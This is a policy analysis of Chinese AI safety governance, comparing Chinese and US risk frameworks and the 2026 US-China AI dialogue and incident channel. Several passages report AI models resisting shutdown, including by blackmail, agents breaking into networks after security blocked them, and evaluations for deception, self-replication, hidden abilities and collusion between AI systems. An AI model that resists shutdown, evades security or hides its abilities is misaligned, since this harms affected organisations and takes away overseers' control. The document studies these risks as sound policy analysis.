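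CAICT did much more work on cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. These are the kind of dangerous-capability tests that English-language safety frameworks call for, although the models were already public. ChinAI adds that CAICT left out the models' names in most of its results, which makes it harder for outsiders to hold a developer to account.

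CAICT says Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. In one of its examples, CAICT and the company Ant Group examined the step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produces before it answers. They checked it for sensitive content, whereas some Western researchers monitor such reasoning for signs of deception. They found sensitive content in 6% of cases and called it a "new type of content security risk".

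### CAICT's second report

CAICT published a separate report on AI safety two months later. Its four authors are affiliated with CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. They write that global attention is moving from "macro" risks to the practical problems that hold back the use of AI in industry.

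CAICT's January 2026 report treats loss of control as a serious risk. It describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to prevent its own shutdown in up to 84% of cases. CAICT recommends disguised tests to catch models that hide their abilities. It also advises developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's safety framework as an example.

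The paper concedes that companies find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons. The November ranking requires an estimate of likelihood, and if nobody can make one, a low rank may only mean that the risk is poorly understood.

### A warning about human survival

The World Internet Conference became an international organization in July 2022, with headquarters in Beijing. Its founders include the registry that manages China's internet addresses, a global association of mobile operators, CNCERT, Alibaba and Tencent, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). The CAC, China's main AI regulator, organizes the conference's annual forum, so the conference's reports can reach the regulator directly.

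In November 2025 the conference's AI safety program released *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The drafting team came from Zeng's institutes, the academy's university and the conference. About 40 experts contributed, including staff from Alibaba, Tencent and several foreign universities. Two were from CAICT, which shows that these groups overlap. Contributors did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

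Zeng, Wang and colleagues warn of threats to strategic security, international peace and "even human survival". They expect the danger to grow as AI approaches general intelligence and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their examples include power cuts, paralyzed transport and financial failures that spread across borders, as well as autonomous weapons that go out of control and escalate a local conflict.

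The report proposes much stronger action than CAICT does. If experts identified a potentially catastrophic risk, countries could activate an emergency mechanism to stop dangerous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, and block the release of a model. This would extend emergency response to the period before an accident, for which the Chinese emergency guide for chatbots offers the least guidance. But the report does not specify who would decide that a risk was catastrophic, and no existing body has the power to enforce such a decision worldwide.

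The report also draws lessons from public health, nuclear safety, aviation, shipping, trade and climate policy. One lesson, from the World Health Organization, is to share information about outbreaks and respond quickly across borders. Zeng's team cautions that governments cannot simply copy these systems, because AI can act on its own and affects many fields at once. The team apparently considered borrowing from public health compatible with their fear for human survival.

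The passage on preventing loss of control recommends wider use of "basic principles for trustworthy AI", which the report elsewhere credits to official Chinese documents. The experts were repeating the regulator's ideas on this point, so their report is weak evidence that they influenced the regulator. The conference's leaders also gave the subject little attention. AI Safety in China found that official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety.

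### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research center, and Concordia AI is a Beijing organization that promotes international cooperation on AI safety. In July 2025 they published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a set of recommendations for companies that develop general-purpose models. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks to society.

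The framework sets two thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit how people can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

An assessment of a model's risk has to consider where the model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and what the model can do. A model that can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus, for example, poses less risk in a closed laboratory with a few trusted users than as a free download.

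The two organizations clearly borrowed from English-language company frameworks. The yellow and red lines work much like the "if-then" rules of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the main dangers are also similar: cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that evades control. But the Chinese framework also draws on international standards for managing risk in any organization, and it includes accidents and wider social effects that companies' frameworks often leave out.

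The laboratory then used the framework to test current models in seven areas, including self-replication, deception and secret cooperation between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The results date from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but they show that a state-backed laboratory was testing for the dangers that CAICT's November report left out.

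Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* praises the Shanghai laboratory for some of China's best work on dangerous abilities. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, which Zhou calls the "AI-45° Law" after the line this would make on a graph of one against the other. Logogram is less impressed by Zhou's plan for making general AI safe, which it says points to research areas without explaining how they would solve the problem.

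### Who could order a halt

The Shanghai framework is voluntary, so a developer could cross a red line and continue. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed to remedy this by giving the State Council legal power to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI systems, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou cites scientists' warnings that superintelligent AI could threaten human survival.

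Zhou's proposal goes further than California's law, which relies mainly on disclosure. But Zhou would add the power to suspend AI after China has passed a general AI law, and admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one now.

Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, raises a similar concern by drawing on industrial safety. Weng uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for the worst AI accidents and argues that existing research treats AI too much like an ordinary social risk. Weng recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems, and wants to stop harm from passing to later generations. A doctoral researcher has no authority over policy, but the paper shows that concern about lasting catastrophe can start from "bottom-line thinking" and an industrial accident.

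### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to the British and American safety institutes of 2023. During 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the Chinese equivalent. The government avoided choosing one by combining them in a network.

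Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, were the most closely involved in building the association. Yao, Xue and Fu all work at Tsinghua University, where the association has its address. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Another member, a research center under the industry ministry, had done little work on AI safety and may have joined to provide administrative support or to represent industry's interest in growth.

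Fu said that the association had government support, but its relationship with the government is unclear. As of June 2025, it had no visible budget, staff or research teams of its own. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. The Chinese association can speak for China at meetings with foreign institutes and advise the government, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself. It has no apparent power to stop a company from releasing a model.

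Its name also suits two audiences, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the organization largely to gain a place in international discussions, although they believe that its leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

The association's members, led by CAICT, have also launched *AI Security and Safety Commitments* for companies. These grew out of a pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made in December 2024. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. The commitments cover frontier safety research as well as data, models and infrastructure. Like the companies' promises in Seoul, they are voluntary.

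### Do advisers shape policy?

The most traceable example of expert influence is the demand for permanent human control of AI, which appeared in the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms before Xi adopted it. Singer and colleagues report that Xue Lan chaired the advisory committee that published those norms. This sequence fits the view that experts' ideas become policy, but the Party values control so highly that it might have reached the same position without Xue.

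Experts have also helped to change a binding rule, the 2023 measures on generative AI. In an interview cited by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who contributed to the World Internet Conference report, discusses how experts shaped the amendments. The final measures were less restrictive than the draft and gave development the same weight as safety. Expert influence therefore does not always favor caution, and many of the experts whom officials consult may be more worried about slowing the industry down.

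Zhou Bowen heads Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's AI safety working group, so he may have the most direct opportunity to turn expert concern into rules. If a future TC260 standard includes yellow and red lines, they will be easy to trace to the laboratory, but the committee did not include tests for catastrophic abilities in its priorities for 2026.

### Which experts do foreigners hear?

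English-language readers may get a misleading impression of Chinese opinion because they hear most often from the experts who share their fears. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American nonprofit MIRI, shows how this can happen. MIRI warns of human extinction from superintelligence, and it set out to collect statements showing that China wants to cooperate. The memo features Zeng Yi in four of its 12 entries but omits CAICT's ranking, so a reader could easily conclude that Zeng's views are typical.

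Logogram answers a related suspicion, that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk mainly to reassure foreigners. Most of the statements it cites were in Chinese, many of them from speeches to Chinese audiences, with no publicity abroad. This is good evidence that the speakers were not simply trying to reassure foreigners. It doesn't show that they are typical, because Logogram chose three of the scientists who had spoken most about safety. Some may also have wanted to look farsighted, as Logogram acknowledges, and one of the three, Zhang Bo, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

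These scientists' statements in Chinese can also differ from what a foreign reader expects. In 2022 Zhang said that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhang was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and at the time dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Huang later argued for strengthening safeguards instead of limiting AI's capabilities, but Logogram notes that the academy has produced little safety research.

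Concordia AI also has a large influence on what foreigners hear, because it publishes AI Safety in China, organizes meetings between Chinese and Western experts, and helped write the Shanghai framework. It has an interest in showing that Chinese concern about frontier risks is growing, but its newsletter has also reported contrary evidence, namely that CAICT ranked loss of control low and that the World Internet Conference's main sessions did not discuss AI safety.

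Singer and colleagues call the association's outlook a minority position in Chinese AI policy. CAICT's November report supports that judgment better than a collection of quotations would, because CAICT wrote it in Chinese and had little reason to please foreign safety researchers.

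## What China says abroad, and the 2026 talks with the United States

Many of the Chinese government's best-known statements on AI risk were aimed at least partly at foreigners. If officials spoke of catastrophe only to foreign audiences, the case for reading Chinese policy as concerned with catastrophic risk would be much weaker. Their statements since 2023 vary with the audience, but the most alarming ones are not always aimed at foreigners.

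### Bletchley and China's own proposals

In November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on frontier AI. The declaration uses the vocabulary of English-language safety research. It warns of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. It gives special attention to cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also warns that people may fail to control systems that do not follow human intentions.

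Two weeks earlier, Xi Jinping had announced China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which contains nothing about catastrophe. It starts from development and fairness, stating that all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and that none should use technological monopolies to cut others off from the supply chain. The initiative proposes testing and managing AI according to its level of danger and responding quickly to problems. It also calls for keeping AI under human control and out of the hands of terrorists and organized criminals.

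At Bletchley, China's delegate, vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, spoke about countries' equal rights to AI. China was arguing for a text about fairness, though the declaration it signed there was about catastrophe. Both texts were for foreign readers, so they differ because of who led the drafting. What Chinese officials themselves wrote for foreigners was less alarming than TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned the following year that AI might seize control from humans.

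China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, has more detail on safety. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) lists the plan's proposals, including risk assessments, emergency response, safety tests that countries would mutually recognize, and a global framework for sharing threat information. The plan came out under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and no agency has publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

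Some speakers at the conference went further than the plan. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured to the Politburo three months before, warned that AI that controls its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CAICT's report that November left out these dangers. This is the best example of a Chinese institution sounding more alarmed in front of foreigners than at home. But CAICT discussed biological and chemical weapons in its next Chinese report, so the contrast may be due as much to different authors as to different audiences.

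### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi gave the opening speech at the same conference a year later. It was his first appearance there, and the government published the full text, unlike his remarks to the Politburo. In the official English version, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, asked four questions:

- "How to get along with thinking machines?"
- How can people ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions?
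- How can governance adapt to the ethical challenges of technology?
- How can AI benefit everyone when the divide between countries keeps widening?

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released two months later, cites four "questions of the times". These are almost certainly Xi's, since the number and the phrase match. The official translation has "questions posed by our times", but China Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) uses the shorter wording. Only the first two have much to do with losing control of AI, and the last is about inequality between countries.

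Risk was the second of Xi's four main themes, after openness and before cultural diversity and global governance. He proposed to foreigners much the same public-safety measures he had given his own officials at the Politburo in April 2025: laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also asked for AI that is "always under human control".

Near the end of the speech, Xi said governments should keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. He had used the term at a Politburo session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. Because he raised the idea with Chinese leaders before raising it with foreigners, it is less likely that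 he adopted it only for diplomatic effect.

Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks". The Chinese word translated here as "secondary" (衍生) is the one the AI Safety Governance Framework uses for "derivative" risks. TC260 had used both terms in version 2.0 of the framework, ten months before the speech. Xi or his speechwriters seem to have adopted the regulator's vocabulary, but the shared terms don't show which of the many risks in those categories he had in mind.

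Arcesati thinks the word "inherent" may show concern about flaws in the models themselves, but she doubts that the leadership worries, as Western researchers do, about AI pursuing goals of its own. In an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, "human control" included preserving people's judgment and power in general. Someone who let a perfectly obedient chatbot make every decision could lose control in that sense.

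Some of the speech was aimed at foreign governments. Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials often use to criticize American limits on chip exports. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised to help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. He said nothing about political security or core socialist values, which come first in many domestic documents. The nearest equivalent was his request that AI not erode "the diversity of world civilizations".

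### Three summits in 2026

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the talks stalled after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

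The talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Analysts at Fudan noted that this shifted attention from military rivalry to an enemy both governments could accept, such as a terrorist group using a model to attack the financial system. The idea was already acceptable to Beijing, since Xi's 2023 initiative had called for keeping AI from terrorists and criminals. But it covers only misuse, not a model that escapes its developer's control.

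Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents related to national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, presumably meaning the first since the talks resumed. Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

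The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The two governments described all three meetings differently.

| Meeting in 2026 | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Government talks on AI, to promote its development and governance | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| September, Washington | Continue talks on AI, prevent its "misuse and abuse", and keep it under human control | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for SI incidents |
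| November, Shenzhen | Prevent AI *anquan* risks and keep AI always under human control | Humans must take part in any major military action that involves AI |

The September accounts differ partly because China's foreign ministry summarized a conversation, as Stan (2026) describes in *‘Always under human control’*, while the White House listed results. Within days, Chinese state television also reported the dialogue and the channel, and both governments spoke of exchanging views on "risks" and "benefits".

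The American name for the talks, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump uses it for all AI. According to CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and on September 29 he ordered the American government to adopt his term. The talks can therefore cover ordinary chatbots, and their name is not evidence that either government fears AI escaping human control.

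The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new name, but Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". In a reply carried by Beijing News, the foreign ministry's spokesperson still used the old term when asked about the change. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence (人工智能) and Trump of super intelligence (超级智能). The most sweeping remark about AI in the Chinese record of the September talks is also Trump's. He says that it "concerns the future of humanity". Chinese officials wrote that record, so the phrasing may be theirs.

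### What came of the November round

The two governments had agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue by November. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. Sharing them would have added significantly to China's own assessments, which deal mostly with content.

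Neither government's account of Shenzhen mentions an exchange of testing methods or a separate round of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held such a round. The main result Bessent reported afterward was about weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

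If both governments keep to it, this promise would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to non-nuclear forces. But Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general call for human control and does not mention the military. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Neither has defined a "major" action, and "involving" a human could mean anything from having a person make the decision to having one glance at a screen before approving it.

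The leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for the whole relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why both sides can accept an incident channel

If AI agents from an American company escaped a safety test and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials would see a cyberattack from the United States and might assume that the American government had ordered it. Washington could promptly send a message explaining that it was an accident and how to block the agents. The two countries could use the same channel for such messages even though a Chinese emergency official would see them as ordinary cross-border incident reports and an English-speaking safety researcher would see them as early warnings of loss of control.

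Reported incidents make the example plausible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that American models had refused to help defend it because of their safeguards. His team used an open Chinese model instead. CCTV also reported that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health database in June after security measures blocked its search for data.

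Chinese experts were already familiar with the idea of crisis communication on AI. During the 2025 conference in Shanghai, Tsinghua University institutes, Concordia AI and Western organizations held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The usual historical comparison is the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous.

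The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 may be a closer precedent. It gave American and Soviet ships common rules and signals for avoiding collisions, without requiring the two navies to trust each other or become smaller. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin points to it in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He thinks the AI equivalent would be a shared list of incident types, a standard reporting form and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent.

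The new channel has no published version of any of these. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define "incident". Days before the Shenzhen summit, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already working.

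The two framings could conflict over what counts as an incident. If the two governments adopt a threshold based on damage, as in China's grading rules for cybersecurity incidents, they will mostly use the channel to report accidents that have already happened. A lower threshold, like California's, would give more warning, but each government would have to tell its main rival about failures inside its own companies.

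Reporting a failure also reveals something about what a country's models can do, so both governments have a reason not to report one. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries would then develop ways to check one another's compliance, and later set up a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with the alerts, which are easier to agree on because they do not restrict what anyone may build.

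### Xi asks for safeguards and Trump resists them

Hours before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He claimed that China took the same position. Standing beside Trump at the White House that day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

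They repeated the exchange in Shenzhen, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Their positions were the reverse of what a reader might expect, which is that an American president would talk about catastrophe and a Chinese one about development. In the United States, the strongest warnings that autumn came from AI companies and scientists rather than the White House.

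The contrast is sharper in public than in the negotiations. While Trump was rejecting guardrails, his treasury secretary was proposing the incident system, and it was the American side that spoke of testing models before release. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi wants global governance under the United Nations, though he has proposed no limit on how capable AI may become.

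Skeptics argue that Xi's language serves diplomacy. Roytburg notes that Xi's phrase about human control closely resembled what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and that it let Beijing appear responsible while Trump resisted rules. China also gave up nothing by using the phrase, which could help it win support among developing countries or argue for looser chip controls. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, links the new emphasis on safety to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

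Graylin's conversations in Shanghai support the skeptics. People close to Chinese regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from AI laboratories' priorities. He expects American proposals about it to make little progress, and thinks cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks is more likely to succeed. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote for the same publication, was more hopeful. He called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Both accounts could be right if the leadership's language has changed faster than the work of regulators and companies.

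Chinese state media also voice alarm about AI to their own public, which counts against the idea that the alarm is meant only for foreign audiences. In October 2026, CCTV's program on the talks said the threat from AI was comparable to nuclear weapons in several respects, and perhaps harder to deal with. This comparison is close to the one in the 2023 extinction statement, though the program made it while discussing military AI. The program also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that rival countries can cooperate because none of them wants AI to take over. Most of its examples of dangerous AI were American, including a military system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, so viewers could easily have concluded that AI is a catastrophic risk mainly when Americans build it.

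Graylin accepts much of the skeptical argument about Beijing's motives but does not think it should determine American policy. He thinks an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the status quo and gives each country something it can verify. Shared incident definitions and jointly recognized tests would meet that standard even if China agreed to them for the sake of its image. A general promise to keep AI under human control would not, because neither government could tell whether the other had broken it.

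## What the documents share and where they differ

Chinese and American documents name many of the same dangers from AI, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, concludes that the vocabulary differs and the legal instruments are often incompatible, but that "the underlying worry converges". That conclusion fits the dangers the documents list, but the two sides agree much less on how severe a danger must be to count, who would be at fault and who should have prevented it. The two countries can't reliably report AI incidents to each other until they agree on what an incident is.

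The table divides each side's documents in two, because some of the largest differences are between documents from the same country.

| | Chinese accident and emergency rules | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | California's law and company frameworks | Existential-risk writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Deaths, injuries, losses, public disorder | Anything from bad training data to threats to human survival | Mass casualties or very large losses | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential |
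| Weight of extreme cases | The same top grade as any very serious accident | A few passages on catastrophe | Thresholds that trigger safeguards or reports | More than everything else |
| Cause of harm | Hazards that people failed to find or fix | Flaws in AI, misuse, wider social effects | Dangerous abilities of the most capable models | Mostly AI with goals that people do not share |
| Who must act | The business first, then rising levels of government | Government, companies and industry bodies | The developer | Developers and governments, often across borders |
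| When | When a hazard or an early sign appears | Throughout a system's life | Before release, and again after incidents | Before anyone builds the dangerous system |

### Harm and extreme cases

Chinese documents include harms to the political order that California's law on AI catastrophe does not cover. A fabricated video of a senior leader that set off unrest would be near the top of state security minister Chen Yixin's list of risks even if nobody died. Existential-risk writers have nearly the opposite political worry. Their usual example is a regime that uses technology to stay in power forever.

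*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as deaths, injuries or property losses "on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse", a threshold somewhere between a factory accident and extinction. Emergency officials could work with this definition, since they already plan for earthquakes. But the threshold is loose, because one major earthquake can kill a hundred times as many people as another.

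According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), American debate focuses on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful technology that they can govern. This difference probably explains a good deal about how each side treats extreme cases. Officials who expect warning signs and working controls can treat a disaster as a severe form of the risks they know how to manage, whereas researchers who think the controls themselves may fail cannot.

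In a May 2026 ChinaTalk discussion, Julian Gewirtz, a former senior White House official for China, said the Chinese Communist Party under Xi had "the most catastrophic worst-case scenario planning mentality" of any regime he could think of. The host, Jordan Schneider, added that the existential-risk framing had spread far less in China than in Berkeley. These claims are compatible, because the worst case a government plans for can be a war or an uprising rather than an existential risk from AI.

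Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan comes closer to the English-language view. In an interview with Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, he called loss of control the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk. He also argued that people could not solve new problems by relying on past experience, because technologies that society once had decades to absorb can now arrive "like a tsunami". China's accident grades depend on such past experience.

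Some English-language researchers have started to grade loss of control by severity. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, studied definitions from aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and AI, and proposed three degrees: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. An emergency ministry would find a scale like this easy to use. Judging by the names, it separates failures that stay within limits from those that do not, a distinction missing from the Chinese accident grades.

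### Causes, and who has to act

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that most existing frameworks trace loss of control to the model itself, for example to deception or gradual changes in its behavior. The paper also looks at the organization. It treats loss of control inside an AI company as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop AI's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. For example, a company that needs a week to undo a change has lost control if the change causes serious harm within an hour.

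A Chinese work-safety inspector could easily use this definition, because a company could test itself against it in a drill. TC260 takes a similar approach in a 90-page report on AI agents. According to AI Safety in China, the report lists 11 threats and focuses mainly on near-term failures such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and faults that spread between systems. But it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Of the five points, some of the newer Chinese and English-language work is most similar on the cause of harm.

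The Chinese and English documents are further apart on terrorism. American writers who want to make AI risk concrete often describe a terrorist with a biological weapon. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people in China had long been more skeptical of this danger. His explanation, which he called a "half-baked take", was that the Party fears the United States much more than it fears foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed. He attributed the skepticism to Chinese assumptions about how much AI adds to what attackers can already do, and thought those assumptions might be changing. If he is right, good evidence from testing could persuade Beijing to take the danger more seriously, but it might not if Sheehan is right.

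Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework divides responsibility for safety among many parties, while California places it mainly on the developer. CNR reports that under the framework, government departments are to concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring, and companies are to build safety into every step from design to retirement. A cybersecurity industry representative added that trade bodies could circulate case studies and incident notices.

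Practice does not quite follow the documents, and a heavily regulated industry may do less about catastrophic risk than a lightly regulated one, at least for a time. According to Sheehan, Chinese laboratories have so many legal obligations that they add little voluntary testing for frontier risks, while American laboratories, with few obligations until recently, put a lot of work into it. SCSP finds that Chinese developers' most immediate worry is usually violating the content rules, which could jeopardize their business. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results.

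Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) reports that many Chinese experts think China already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance. Some reasonably ask why the United States, which has no basic federal framework, presents itself as the leader on safety. But the same article finds that attention in China was still mainly on chip restrictions, model registration, content compliance and copyright, so even a comprehensive system can include little on catastrophic risk.

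The difference over timing may shrink. In a DigiChina forum after Xi's speech of July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu wrote in the same forum that China at the time emphasized the safety of applications and imposed only "modest requirements" on the underlying models.

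### A chemical plant accident on two scales

Suppose an AI system that controls a chemical plant fails, and the resulting explosion kills 35 people, seriously injures 10 and causes 400 million yuan in direct losses (about $57 million at seven yuan to the dollar).

| | The accident | China's highest accident grade | California's threshold for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 35 | 30 or more: reached | No separate figure |
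| Serious injuries | 10 | 100 or more: not reached | No separate figure |
| Deaths and serious injuries together | 45 | No combined figure | More than 50: not reached |
| Losses | 400 million yuan | 100 million yuan or more: reached | More than $1 billion: not reached |

An accident needs to meet only one threshold to receive a Chinese grade, and this one meets two of the thresholds for "extremely serious". The central government would lead the investigation, and managers could go to prison. In California, the accident falls six short of the casualty threshold, and its losses are about 6% of the financial threshold.

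More deaths might not change the result under California's SB 53. The law covers only frontier models, which most industrial control systems are not, and it also requires the harm to come from help with a weapon, an autonomous crime, or an escape from control. A valve that stays open because of a software error fits none of these. If the plant did run on a frontier model and its operators had lost control of the model, a single death would be enough to require a report to the state, but the law would still not class it as a catastrophe.

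If the failure somehow led to 35 million deaths, the Chinese grade would stay the same, because "extremely serious" is the highest grade. California's category would also stay the same once the accident passed the threshold, because the law has no level above "catastrophic". Whatever the label, both governments would respond differently to 35 million deaths than to a factory fire, and China's emergency plan tells officials to respond more strongly to extreme events. The missing levels matter more before a disaster, because someone who plans only by grade has no reason to spend more on preventing the larger one.

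Existential-risk writers give priority to the larger disaster even if it is extremely unlikely. If an accident that kills 35 people has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year, and a disaster that kills 35 million has a one-in-a-million chance, the expected toll is 3.5 deaths a year from the accident and 35 from the disaster. Preventing the disaster is then worth ten times as much as preventing the accident.

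But if the chance of the disaster is one in a hundred million, its expected toll is only 0.35 deaths a year, a tenth of the accident's. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these two probabilities, yet the choice determines which risk takes priority. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates matters in practice. It also makes the Chinese documents' habit of starting with past accidents easier to defend than it first appears.

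Even 35 million deaths would be about 0.4% of the people now alive. Under Bostrom's definition, such a disaster would be existential only if it prevented humanity from ever recovering, so the cases that concern him most are even more extreme.

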